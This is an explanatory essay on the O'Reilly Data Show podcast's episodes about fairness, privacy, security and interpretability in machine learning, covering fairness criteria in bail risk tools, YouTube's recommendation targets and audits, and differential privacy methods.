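# The O'Reilly Data Show podcast on fairness, privacy, security and interpretability in machine learning

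## The podcast, its audience and Lorica's list of risks

The O'Reilly Data Show was a podcast on data science, data engineering and machine learning that O'Reilly Media, a technical publisher and conference organiser, released from 2014 to 2019. Ben Lorica founded and hosted it. Every two weeks or so he interviewed a researcher, engineer, company founder or writer, mostly about tools such as databases, systems for streaming data and deep learning software. In a small group of episodes, nearly all from April 2018 to March 2019, guests discussed whether machine learning systems treat people fairly, how much the systems reveal about the people in their data, how attackers can corrupt them, and whether anyone can explain their outputs. Much of what these guests offered was practical advice to companies, which researchers and regulators have since had years to test.

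*The science of moving dots* (Lorica, 2014) introduced the first episode on 19 November 2014. It was an interview with Rajiv Maheswaran, whose company analysed the movements of players in professional sports. Lorica's last episode as host was number 136, on machine learning for business analytics, dated 10 October 2019 in O'Reilly's podcast feed. O'Reilly's (2014) SoundCloud playlist for the show holds 136 recordings totalling 87 hours and 7 minutes, an average of a little over 38 minutes each.

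Lorica was also O'Reilly's chief data scientist and chaired the Strata Data Conference, a trade event that O'Reilly ran with the software company Cloudera. He had previously worked in direct marketing, consumer research, targeted advertising and financial engineering, so he came to fairness and privacy with experience building commercial models.

### The nine episodes

Going by the episode list on Gradient Flow, Lorica's website, nine of the 136 episodes (just under 7%) are mainly about fairness, privacy, security or interpretability, which is how well people can understand the way a model reaches its outputs. Eight of the nine fall between episodes 97 and 122, where they make up nearly a third of the episodes.

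| No. | Date | Guest | Affiliation at the time | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 23 Feb 2017 | Parvez Ahammad | Instart Logic | Attacks on models; explainability |
| 97 | 12 Apr 2018 | Guillaume Chaslot | AlgoTransparency | YouTube's recommendations |
| 102 | 21 Jun 2018 | Andrew Burt, Steven Touw | Immuta | Managing models nobody can fully explain |
| 103 | 5 Jul 2018 | Aurélie Pols | Mind Your Privacy | European privacy law and data ethics |
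| 105 | 2 Aug 2018 | Chang Liu | Georgian Partners | Adding noise to protect privacy |
| 109 | 27 Sep 2018 | Sharad Goel, Sam Corbett-Davies | Stanford University | Mathematical definitions of fairness |
| 111 | 25 Oct 2018 | Alon Kaufman | Duality Technologies | Computing on encrypted data |
| 117 | about 17 Jan 2019 | Andrew Burt | Immuta | Machine learning and information security |
| 122 | 28 Mar 2019 | Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh | Microsoft Research | Testing interpretability on people |

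(The dates for Pols and Kaufman come from the podcast directory podm8. Burt's second episode has no published date on O'Reilly's site. The directory puts the episode before it at 3 January 2019, and the fortnightly schedule does the rest.)

Which episodes to count is a matter of judgement. Maryam Jahanshahi talked about fairness in recruiting (episode 118), Siwei Lyu about fake media (119) and Kartik Hosanagar about the growing power of algorithms (121). Nick Pentreath of IBM covered two toolkits, one for measuring fairness and one for testing models against attack, in a wider conversation about software (128). The share is still below 10% if these four episodes are included.

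Two developments may help explain why the episodes clustered in 2018. In *Managing risk in machine learning models*, Lorica (2018) wrote that "high-profile examples of models gone awry" had made companies want better tools and processes. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which sets rules for how organisations handle personal data, also took effect in May 2018, between the episode with Chaslot and the one with Burt and Touw.

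For most episodes, the written record O'Reilly published consists only of an introduction by Lorica, two or three edited excerpts and some links. Goel and Corbett-Davies talked for 34 minutes, which is around 5,000 words at an ordinary speaking pace, but the excerpts that Lorica (2018) printed in *Why it's hard to design fair machine learning models* total roughly 400. For Poursabzi-Sangdeh's episode, *It's time for data scientists to collaborate with researchers in other disciplines* (Lorica, 2019) has five bullet points and no excerpts. One of the bullet points is "The limitations of current model interpretability methods", but Lorica doesn't say what those limitations are. Guests may well have made qualifications, or whole arguments, that the notes omit.

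### Conferences and commercial interests

Lorica drew guests from the Strata conferences and promoted the conferences to listeners. According to the notes to O'Reilly's *Data regulations and privacy discussions are still in the early stages*, he recorded the conversation with Pols at the London conference in May 2018, a couple of days before the GDPR took effect. Touw referred in his episode to a talk he had given at the same event, and Chaslot spoke there six weeks after his episode came out. The notes to Ahammad's episode ended with an advertisement for his session in San Jose the following month. Introducing Burt's second episode, Lorica mentioned a tutorial that Burt would help to teach in March 2019. Goel presented *The measure and mismeasure of fairness in machine learning* (2019) in San Francisco on 27 March 2019, and Kaufman and Vinod Vaikuntanathan presented *Machine learning on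 encrypted data* (2019) there the same day.

The paying audience at Strata built or bought data systems for companies, and the show's advice is for them. Lorica was not asking questions for the people a model scores, such as borrowers, defendants and job applicants, though some of his guests spoke up on their behalf.

Several guests also stood to gain if listeners followed their advice. Kaufman was chief executive and co-founder of Duality, a startup that built tools for analysing encrypted data. In O'Reilly's *Machine learning on encrypted data*, he said such computation was becoming feasible and immediately added, "This is the right time to build a company." Touw was co-founder and chief technology officer of Immuta, which sold data management tools to data science teams, and Burt was its chief privacy officer. Liu worked for the investment firm Georgian Partners. According to TWIML's *exploring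 machine learning privacy*, the firm offered the privacy software Liu's team was developing only to its partners and portfolio companies. Pols worked for a privacy consultancy, and Chaslot ran a consulting firm as well as the non-profit organisation in the table.

Lorica's introductions name each guest's employer, and in a later episode on time series he disclosed that he was an adviser to one guest's company. A guest with a commercial interest may be right that "this is now practical", but the claim needs checking against someone who wasn't selling the product. This concern applies less to Goel, Corbett-Davies and Poursabzi-Sangdeh, who spoke as researchers.

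### Models, training data, classifiers and deployment

The guests took some vocabulary for granted. A *model*, in their sense, is a program whose behaviour developers fit to data instead of writing out as rules. Suppose a bank wants to predict which loan applicants will repay. It gathers records of past borrowers, with details such as income, debts and payment history, and a label showing whether each borrower repaid or defaulted. Those records are the *training data*. The developers choose a general form for the model, with many adjustable numbers, and run a procedure that changes the numbers step by step until the model's outputs match the labels as closely as the procedure can make them.

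A *classifier* is a model that sorts cases into categories, such as "will repay" and "will default". Many classifiers first compute a score from the data, such as an estimated 12% chance of default, and someone at the bank then has to choose the cut-off above which it refuses the loan.

To find out how good a model is, developers split their data in two, train on one part and test on the other, as Ahammad explained in *Building machine learning solutions that can withstand adversarial attacks* (Lorica, 2017). The test is informative only if the data resembles the cases that will come later, an assumption statisticians call stationarity. Ahammad said this assumption fails in security work because someone is actively trying to break whatever classifier the defenders choose.

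*Deployment* means using the model on live cases, where nobody knows the right answer yet. The assumption can fail here without any attacker, for example if a recession changes who defaults or the bank opens branches in a country where its old records are a poor guide. Even when the assumption holds, a high test score means only that the outputs often match the labels. The bank can't learn from it which groups of applicants the errors affect, whether an outsider could recover a borrower's details from the model, or what to tell an applicant who asks for a reason.

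### Lorica's argument

Lorica (2018) discussed those omissions in *Managing risk in machine learning*, a keynote he gave in a ten-minute slot at Strata in New York on 12 September 2018. He had given a keynote on privacy alone in San Jose that March. He later published his slides and notes from the New York keynote as an essay with the same title, which is easy to confuse with the title of the episode with Burt and Touw.

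In his Gradient Flow essay, Lorica begins by observing that companies were only starting to deploy models and that problems arise after deployment. Drawing on a post by David Talby, he warns that accuracy may degrade, that models need customising for particular places and uses, and that the real modelling work begins once a system is in production. He then argues that doing well on statistical measures (accuracy) or commercial ones (revenue, clicks) is not enough. Credit scoring and health care need explainable models, while self-driving cars and medical applications need safety and sound estimates of error. He develops two topics from this wider list, privacy and fairness.

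Lorica is fairly hopeful about privacy. He describes four families of techniques for learning from data without exposing it. He says Google already used one of them in production, and that speed is the main obstacle to another, computing on encrypted data.

Researchers had proposed many mathematical criteria for a fair classifier. Corbett-Davies and Goel sorted these into three groups and found limitations in every group. Lorica concludes that a company cannot put its algorithm through a set of procedures and get back "a clean bill of health". What counts as fair depends on the domain, the context and the time frame. He cites researchers at Berkeley on the last point, that a rule that looks fair today may have poor long-term effects on the people it was meant to help. He therefore wants people in the process, starting with data scientists who can examine the data and domain experts who can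 judge the model as a whole. A separate group of data scientists, independent of the builders, would check the result. He would also involve lawyers, compliance staff and security specialists.

Lorica seems right that no formula can certify a model as fair, and it was useful to tell an audience of tool buyers so. His alternative is weaker, because if a formula can't certify fairness, a committee can't either. He explains who should be involved, but not how they should settle a disagreement or what finding would oblige them to withdraw the model. The recommendation for independent checkers also comes from a report that Burt co-wrote and Immuta released with a think tank, the Future of Privacy Forum. That doesn't discredit the recommendation, since banks had long reviewed their models in a similar way, but it means the essay and Burt's episodes are not separate pieces of evidence for it.

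The list also has two gaps. Every technique in the essay's "Privacy and security" section protects the confidentiality of data. The essay does not cover attacks that change what a model does, which Ahammad had described on the show eighteen months earlier, beyond a closing remark that the industry would have to grapple with AI security. The second gap is reliability and safety, which Lorica says "are going to be extremely important" but acknowledges he has not touched on. None of the nine episodes was mainly about safety either.

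### What practitioners said they checked

O'Reilly surveyed Lorica's audience in June 2018, and some of the more than 11,400 people who answered were already doing what he asked. *O'Reilly Survey* (2018) reported that 40% of respondents checked for fairness and bias and 43% for privacy. At companies with extensive experience of machine learning, the figures were 54% and 53%. A fuller list in BigDATAwire's *It's Still Early Days for Machine Learning Adoption* (2018) put explainability and transparency well ahead, at 65%.

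With a sample that size, chance would shift a figure like 40% by less than one percentage point. The bigger problem is that O'Reilly sent the survey to people who had attended its data and AI conferences or used its material on related topics, and those people chose whether to reply. Lorica told TechTarget that he wanted to see whether impressions from "a rather biased sample" held in the broader community, but surveying O'Reilly's own customers could only partly test that. People who go to talks on responsible machine learning are probably more likely than most to check for bias, so the true rates across industry may well have been lower.

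Also, 49% of respondents had not yet put any model into production, so when they said they checked for fairness, they can only have been describing an intention or a habit formed on prototypes. The gap between experienced companies and the rest is more interesting, but it need not mean that experience teaches people to check, because companies with models in production for over five years are likely to be larger and more heavily regulated. In *5 findings from O'Reilly's machine learning adoption survey companies should know*, Lorica and Nathan expected more companies to become capable of addressing fairness as tutorials and training materials appeared, though O'Reilly itself sold training.

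A second survey, *AI Adoption in the Enterprise*, produced much gloomier headlines. Alsop (2019) reported in *Major security, privacy and ethical blind spots in AI development* that 73% of respondents did not check for security vulnerabilities while building models, 59% did not consider fairness, bias or ethical issues, and only 35% checked for privacy problems. About 16% checked for no risks.

The two surveys are weak evidence of a decline. *Three surveys of AI adoption reveal key advice from more mature practices* explains that O'Reilly carried out both in 2018, although the second is usually dated by its year of publication. O'Reilly said that the second survey "drew from the initiated", with 81% of respondents at organisations that already used AI in some way, if only to evaluate it. The questions also differed, since "fairness and bias" had become "fairness, bias or ethical issues".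 The fairness result hardly changed. In the second survey 59% did not consider the matter, so 41% did, against 40% in the first. BigDATAwire had presented the 40% as a sign that companies were embracing fairness, while Alsop presented nearly the same proportion as a blind spot. Only privacy fell, from 43% to 35%, and a change in the respondents or the questions is a likelier explanation than companies losing interest in privacy in the year the GDPR took effect.

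The second survey does add a figure for reliability, which Lorica listed but did not develop. The most common check that Alsop reported was guarding against unexpected outcomes or predictions, at 55%, which is about as close as the survey came to covering reliability. O'Reilly's *AI adoption in the enterprise 2020* (2020) describes a follow-up survey from December 2019, with 1,388 responses. Unexpected outcomes were again the risk that respondents cited most often.

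## Fairness tests and the choice of what a model predicts

In his keynote, Lorica relied on *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018), which was also the subject of the episode with Sharad Goel and his student Sam Corbett-Davies. They divide fairness tests into three groups (anti-classification, classification parity and calibration) and have a different objection to each.

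### The three criteria

Their main example is bail. A model estimates the risk that a defendant will commit a violent crime if released, and a judge detains everyone whose risk is above a cut-off.

*Anti-classification* requires that the model not use protected attributes, such as race, gender or age, or close substitutes for them. In Corbett-Davies and Goel's formal version, two defendants who differ only in a protected attribute must get the same decision.

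*Classification parity* requires an error measure to be equal across groups. The most debated measure is the false positive rate, which here is the share of defendants the judge detains among those who would not have reoffended. With $D=1$ for detention, $Y=1$ for reoffending and $G$ for the group, parity in this rate means that $\Pr(D=1 \mid Y=0, G)$ is the same for every group.

*Calibration* requires that defendants with the same risk score reoffend at the same rate in every group, so $\Pr(Y=1 \mid \text{score}, G)$ must not depend on $G$. If 30% of the white defendants with a score of four reoffend, 30% of the black defendants with a score of four should too.

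The objection to anti-classification is that protected attributes sometimes carry information that helps the people concerned. COMPAS, a commercial tool, scores defendants from one to ten without considering gender. In data from Broward County, Florida, women with a score of seven reoffended less than 50% of the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. Women with a seven were about as risky as men with a five. A judge who relied on the scores would therefore detain some women while releasing more dangerous men. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women for this reason, and its Supreme Court accepted the practice in 2016. The example is convincing for gender, but race is a harder case legally because American courts closely scrutinize any government decision that explicitly depends on it.

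COMPAS was also at the centre of the dispute over classification parity. ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for black defendants than for white ones. Its developers replied that similar proportions of the black and white defendants it flagged as high risk went on to reoffend. Other researchers then proved that when groups reoffend at different rates, no realistic tool can equalise all of these measures at once. Corbett-Davies and Goel don't think equal error rates are worth having, so they disagree with the many people who took this to be a tragic choice between two kinds of fairness.

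### A worked example

An invented example has two groups of 100 defendants. Each defendant's risk is either 0.2 or 0.6, the risk scores are accurate, and the judge detains everyone who scores above 0.5.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with risk 0.2 (released) | 50 | 80 |
| People with risk 0.6 (detained) | 50 | 20 |
| People who would not reoffend | 60 | 72 |
| Detained people who would not reoffend | 20 | 8 |
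| False positive rate | 33% | 11% |

The judge applies the same rule to everyone, but people in group A who would not reoffend are three times as likely to be jailed as people in group B who would not reoffend. This gap arises only because more of group A has a risk of 0.6.

One way to close the gap is to raise B's rate to 33%. The judge would have to detain 24 of the 72 people in B who would not reoffend, 16 more than before. Only 80% of the low-risk people would not reoffend, so to detain 16 more who would not, the judge would have to detain 20 more low-risk people. These people all have the same score, so the judge would have to pick the 20 by lottery, and no one in group A would benefit.

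The other way is to lower group A's rate to 11%, which means releasing about 33 of the 50 people with a risk of 0.6. About 13 of them would not reoffend and would clearly be better off. The other 20 or so would be expected to commit a violent crime, mostly against people they know, so group A would probably bear much of the harm.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how the cut-off was chosen. Suppose detaining someone does harm $c$ and preventing a crime has benefit $b$. Detaining a person with risk $r$ is worthwhile when $rb > c$, so the right cut-off is $c/b$. A cut-off of 0.5 implies that the benefit of preventing a crime is twice the harm of a detention. If one detention does one unit of harm, releasing 33 people avoids 33 units of harm from detention but adds 40 units from crime, and detaining 20 low-risk people does 20 units of harm but prevents only 8, so both changes make things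 worse. Someone who thinks jail is more harmful than this should argue for a higher cut-off for everybody.

Corbett-Davies and Goel ran a similar calculation on the Broward County data, in which police rearrested 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. They assumed a best cut-off of 25%, meaning that society will detain four people to prevent one violent crime. The least costly way to equalise false positive rates was then a cut-off of 31% for black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The 2018 text prints these two figures against the opposite groups, but it goes on to say that the white cut-off is too strict, which only makes sense this way round.)

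False positive rates can also change for reasons unrelated to the judge. In a variant of one of their hypotheticals, police start arresting people in group A for minor drug offences. They arrest 40 people who pose no risk of violence, and the judge releases them all. Group A's false positive rate falls from 20 in 60 to 20 in 100, so by that measure the system has become fairer to group A, even though the only change is the additional arrests.

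### Why calibration is not enough

Corbett-Davies told Lorica that calibration is "necessary for fairness, but it's not good enough". A company can discard useful information and still produce calibrated scores.

Suppose a bank refuses loans to anyone whose risk of default is above 20%. In the north of a city, half the applicants have a risk of 10% and half have a risk of 40%, an average of 25%. In the south, nine in ten have a risk of 10% and the rest 40%, an average of 13%. If the bank looks only at addresses, it gives everyone in the north a score of 25% and everyone in the south 13%. As long as black and white applicants from the same district default equally often, the scores are calibrated by race. But the bank refuses everyone in the north, including the half whose risk is only 10%. If most black applicants live there, it refuses most black applicants. Banks once did much the same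 thing deliberately, a practice called redlining, which is now illegal. A developer who forgets to include income and credit history would get the same result.

### The case for equal error rates

Jailing someone who would have done nothing wrong is still a harm. In group A it happens to 20 people, one in three of those who would have done nothing wrong, compared with one in nine in group B. If group A's higher risk is a result of past discrimination, that discrimination harms its members a second time. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that differences in reoffending have such causes, but say this doesn't make the risk estimates inaccurate.

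I̶t is fair to reply that accuracy was never the complaint.

This objection shows that a single cut-off doesn't settle what is fair, but it doesn't justify requiring equal error rates, since a lottery for low-risk people in group B helps no one. It better supports using supervision or treatment in place of jail, or openly setting different cut-offs. Corbett-Davies and Goel allow for both, and give the example of a policymaker who decides that detaining a single parent does more harm than detaining someone without children.

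A second reply is that measured risk may reflect biased records. Suppose police record every new offence in group A but only two thirds of those in group B. Someone in A with a true risk of 0.6 gets a score of 0.6 and is jailed, while someone in B with the same true risk gets a score of 0.4 and is released. The scores would still look perfectly calibrated when checked against police records. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this problem label bias and say it is perhaps the most serious obstacle in the field. It seriously weakens the case for a single cut-off. However, auditors calculate false positive rates from the same police records, so equalising those rates wouldn't fix the problem either. A large gap in error rates seems more useful as a reason to investigate than as something to eliminate.

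In the Broward County data, the higher false positive rate for black defendants did not come from worse information. A standard measure of accuracy is the chance that a model ranks a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender, and it was 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants. The data therefore doesn't support the argument, made by some researchers, that a parity requirement would push developers to collect better data on the group with more errors. Corbett-Davies and Goel could equalise the false positive rates by making the scores for black defendants less accurate, down to 0.57, where 0.5 is a coin toss. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) had already shown that a calibrated model can satisfy only one error-rate constraint, and that doing so is no better than randomising a share of an existing model's predictions.

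### The criteria since 2018, and language models

Goel and Corbett-Davies later rewrote the paper with three co-authors. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) replace the three groups of definitions with two, one for definitions that limit disparities in the effects of decisions and one for definitions that limit the influence of protected attributes. They also prove that in college admissions, common fairness criteria almost always lead to a class that is both less diverse and less academically prepared than the college could have had by aiming for diversity and preparation directly. They argue that designers should start from the consequences they want.

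Corbett-Davies and colleagues say that researchers increasingly recognise the flaws in the formal definitions of fairness, but that new definitions with similar flaws keep appearing. Legislators have used the formal definitions too. A 2019 bill in Idaho, which did not pass, would have required equal error rates in bail algorithms. Some philosophers disagree with the guests that calibration is necessary, and reject classification parity as well. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) is part of a growing literature on the question.

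All three criteria can be harder to apply to language models, because they assume a decision, a known set of people and usually an outcome that someone can check later. A bank that uses a language model to estimate the risk of default has all of these, so it can calculate error rates and calibration as before. A general-purpose chatbot has no single decision to test. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) argues that the older frameworks become intractable in this setting. Developers can't remove protected attributes from unstructured text, the relevant groups and standards change with every use, and combining several fair components doesn't necessarily produce a fair system.

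Researchers have adapted parts of the old definitions anyway. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes some measures that compare scores for a model's responses across groups and others that compare the probabilities it assigns to words. Demographic parity, in its original form, requires an equal share of positive decisions in each group. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) applies it to reward models, which developers use to grade a language model's answers during training. The adapted test requires the average grade to be about the same for every group. The objection Corbett-Davies made on the show seems to apply to this test too. Average grades could differ because the answers differ in quality, and forcing the averages together would then make the grades less accurate.

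### Choosing the target

Label bias is a problem with the target, the outcome that developers train a model to predict. Goel advised Lorica's listeners to list reasonable targets and see how much the model changes when they switch between them. For bail, developers might train one version on any new arrest, another on arrests for violence and a third on convictions, then score the same defendants with each and count how many move across the cut-off when the target changes. If many do, somebody has to decide what the model should predict, though the choice may matter less if few do.

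Goel admitted that this is very hard in practice. It can also give false reassurance, because arrests and convictions both depend on where police patrol, so versions of a model trained on each could agree while sharing the same bias. According to the critique, arrests for violence may be a safer target, since the racial make-up of people arrested for violent crime roughly matches what victims report. Lenders have an easier time because a missed payment is what they want to predict.

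For a company with a consumer product, the target is often a measure of how much people use it. Five months earlier, Guillaume Chaslot had described how he thought such a target had affected YouTube. Lorica (2018), in *The importance of transparency and user control in machine learning*, introduced him as a former YouTube engineer who had worked on its recommendations. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) cites a January 2018 CNET report that recommendations drove 70% of the time people spent watching.

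Chaslot said that his team's goal was to maximise watch time, and that they blamed the users when the system behaved strangely. He argued that a video claiming the media is lying can increase watch time, because viewers who believe it stop going to other media and spend more time on YouTube. A system that promotes whatever increases watch time will then promote the video, even if nobody at the company agrees with it or has seen it. He expected extreme content in general to do well because it holds people's attention. He thought it would do less well if YouTube aimed for likes, or asked people whether a video had helped them in their lives, but said of such alternatives that "they don't even try".

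### What YouTube says it did

YouTube confirmed the first step of this argument in 2012, when it announced that it was moving from views to watch time. It said it would favour videos that increased viewing "not only on the next view, but also successive views thereafter". Those later views matter in Chaslot's example, because a video that turns people against other media would increase watch time mainly through them.

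The claim that YouTube did not try alternatives looks wrong. *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) quotes a spokeswoman saying the company had changed the algorithm in 2016, two years before the episode, to "focus on satisfaction", using surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. In a 2021 post on its recommendation system, YouTube said it asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, counts only four and five stars as "valued watchtime", and trains a model to predict the ratings of everyone who wasn't asked. Outsiders can't tell how much these signals counted in 2018. YouTube wouldn't tell Bergen and Shaw how it used its metrics to rank videos, or whether it had abandoned watch time. More recently, according to PPC Land, a YouTube director named Beaupré said the weights vary between people and devices, with time spent perhaps mattering more on a television.

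Chaslot's alternatives also have a problem, because people who watch extremist channels tend to like them, as Stanford researcher Becca Lewis pointed out to Bergen and Shaw. The five latest videos on Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. YouTube makes the same point about viewers who are very satisfied with flat-Earth videos. It therefore stopped relying on viewers alone. It trained classifiers on the judgements of human evaluators and, from 2019, demoted "borderline" videos that came close to breaking its rules. YouTube says this led to a 70% drop in the time US viewers spent watching such videos through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to.

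YouTube also disputes that sensational content maximises watch time. It says total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months when it demoted tabloid-style videos. If so, at least some of the content Chaslot worried about reduced watch time as well as being bad for viewers. But the company chose which results to publish, and an average over all viewers could hide a small group who behave as Chaslot described.

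### What the audits found

Researchers outside YouTube have mostly studied where recommendations lead, and their early findings conflicted. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) describes a large 2020 audit that found paths through recommendations to extremist channels, and a 2019 study by Ledwich and Zaitsev that found the algorithm favoured mainstream channels. Neither study could measure what people would have watched without the recommendations.

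Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, estimated this using the viewing histories of 125 real people, chosen to include many heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each person, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from the history. One account then watched the next 60 videos in the history, while the other three followed recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always picking the top suggestion. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the account that copied the person, and the difference was largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. The accounts showed no sign of drifting towards extremes over time. In a separate test, accounts switched from far-right to moderate videos, and far-right suggestions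 almost vanished from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though they lasted longer on the homepage.

This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube was pulling typical viewers towards extremes in 2021 and 2022, when the histories were recorded. It is less informative about how the heavy viewers developed those tastes, since earlier recommendations may have contributed. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, studied 1,181 people in 2020 and found that viewing of extremist channels was concentrated in a small group. People in this group already scored high on racial and gender resentment, and many subscribed to the channels.

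*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes four experiments, with 8,883 people, on whether slanted recommendations change people's minds. In the first three, participants used a copy of YouTube to watch up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, some people saw three suggestions that agreed with it and one that didn't, and others saw two of each. The slanted suggestions changed what people watched. Conservatives chose 12 percentage points fewer liberal videos, about the drop that random clicking would produce. People's attitudes barely changed, and the clearest exceptions were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, both in the third experiment.

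Two other results from Liu and colleagues bear on Chaslot's argument. Slanted suggestions had little effect on trust in the media, and they didn't reliably keep people watching. They added 7.3 minutes in one experiment for moderates who had started with a liberal video, but removed 4.9 minutes in another for moderates who had started with a conservative one. The average session was 23 minutes. However, these were single sessions about ordinary policy disputes. Liu and colleagues avoided subjects such as white nationalism and vaccine scepticism for ethical reasons, and a video attacking the media itself might have a different effect.

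Chaslot was right about the target and its effect on what people see, but wrong that YouTube had tried nothing else. Later studies give little support to the idea that YouTube's recommendations radicalise people on a large scale, though their evidence is weakest for the period he was describing. Liu and colleagues accept that earlier versions of the system may have had radicalising effects that YouTube later fixed, and outside researchers cannot rerun those versions.

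## Privacy: adding noise and computing on encrypted data

Days before the GDPR took effect, Aurélie Pols called it "a starting point" for working out a new balance between companies and the people whose data they use, according to the excerpts on Gradient Flow. She doubted that consent could keep working as more household devices collect data, since giving a fridge permission to share data is "not totally viable" in the long run. She said she asked 20 times a week what data a system collects and passes on by default. She would then start turning things off and see who took responsibility for turning them on again.

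Her advice is easy to follow, and a company can't leak data it never collected, but the advice helps less with data the company needs. A hospital has to keep medical records, so it must decide what it can safely let people calculate from them. Lorica had discussed that problem in his March 2018 keynote, *Privacy in the age of machine learning*. In the essay version on Gradient Flow, he pointed out that privacy violations often involve people who already have permission to see the data.

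### Differential privacy

Suppose a hospital publishes the number of its patients who have diabetes. The number is 130 on Monday and 131 on Tuesday, and only one patient registered in between. Anyone who knows who that patient is can work out that she has diabetes, even though the hospital published only totals.

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, a paper first published in 2006, proposed adding random noise to each answer, in an amount that depends on how far one person could change it. The guarantee they were after is differential privacy. A randomised analysis $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two databases $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one person's data, and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

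$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

In words, adding or removing one person can multiply the probability of any output by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. (Developers of large models usually accept a slightly weaker version, which adds a tiny number $\delta$ to the right-hand side.)

One patient can change the hospital's count by at most 1. The standard method adds noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of $1/\varepsilon$, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls exponentially on both sides. For $\varepsilon=0.5$, the scale is 2 and the standard deviation is about 2.8. The probability density of publishing a number $y$ is proportional to $e^{-|y-130|/2}$ without the new patient and $e^{-|y-131|/2}$ with her. The distances from $y$ to 130 and to 131 differ by at most 1, so the two densities differ by a factor of at most $e^{0.5}$,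 or about 1.65.

Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the new patient had diabetes could therefore be at most 62% sure after seeing Tuesday's figure, and someone who started at 10% could get to about 15%. The published count is within 6 of the true count 95% of the time. An error of that size hardly matters for a count of 13,000 but makes a count of 5 useless.

The guarantee weakens with every answer. An analyst who asked for the same count 100 times and averaged the results would have a typical error of only 0.28, and the total $\varepsilon$ would be 50, which is no protection. The hospital has to limit the total $\varepsilon$ and stop answering when it reaches that limit. It also has to know how much one person can change an answer. If it counts visits instead of patients, someone who came 40 times changes the answer by 40, so the hospital would normally cap the visits it counts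 per person. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) warns that using the data to choose the cap invalidates the formal guarantee unless that step is also protected.

In the keynote essay, Lorica recommended a free tool that did this for SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Uber and the University of California, Berkeley developed it after studying millions of queries at Uber. The main difficulty was handling queries that match rows in one table with rows in another. If a query matches drivers with trips, removing one driver could remove 500 rows from the result, and noise for $\varepsilon=0.5$ would need a scale of 1,000 instead of 2. According to The Living Library's *Uber Releases Open Source Project for Differential Privacy*, the tool could calculate how much one person's data might affect a result without changing the database. University of Vermont's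 *Differential Privacy for SQL Queries* describes parts of the system as "currently being deployed at Uber". Lorica said in WIPO's *The Interplay Between Privacy, Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* that the tool "paves the way" for private analysis in many organisations.

It doesn't seem to have worked out that way. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, lists the project as "deprecated and not maintained", with the last change in December 2019. *PrivateSQL* (2019) had already criticised it for supporting only limited kinds of privacy guarantee, which might not match real policies, and for failing on some nested queries. Uber may well have kept using the method with other code, but a company that adopted the tool on Lorica's advice would have had to maintain it alone within two years.

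### Where to add noise when training a model

A trained model is also calculated from people's data, so the same definition applies to it. In her episode, excerpted on Gradient Flow, Chang Liu listed several places to add the noise.

Developers can add noise to the input data before anyone collects it. Apple does this on people's devices when it gathers statistics on things like emoji use. People then don't have to trust the company, but the statistics are much less accurate. Suppose 10,000 people each answer a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 62% and otherwise give the opposite answer. That also achieves $\varepsilon=0.5$, but the estimated number of yeses has a standard deviation of about 200, compared with 2.8 when a trusted hospital adds the noise to the total. Apple's guarantee covers a single event, such as typing one emoji, so it is weaker for someone who types hundreds.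 Apple does limit how many events each device sends.

Another option is to add noise when combining an ensemble, a group of models that decide together. The developers split the data so that each person's records go to only one model, which means one person can change only one vote. The models then vote on each new case, and the developers add noise to the vote counts. Liu also mentioned adding noise to the final weights, the adjustable numbers in the model. This is simple in principle, but for a neural network it is very hard to work out how far one person's data could have moved the weights, and therefore how much noise to add.

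For neural networks, developers usually add noise to the gradients instead:

1. The program picks a random batch of training examples.
2. For each example separately, it computes the gradient $g_i$, a list of numbers that gives the direction in which to change the weights to reduce the model's error on that example.
3. If a gradient is longer than a fixed limit $C$, the program shrinks it to length $C$, so that no example can have more than a limited effect.
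4. It adds up the gradients and adds random noise, with standard deviation $\sigma C$, to every number in the sum.
5. It divides by the batch size $B$, changes the weights by a small step based on the result, and starts again with a new batch.

As a formula, the noisy gradient is

$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_i g_i\min\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right).$$

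A separate calculation keeps track of the total $\varepsilon$ over all the steps.

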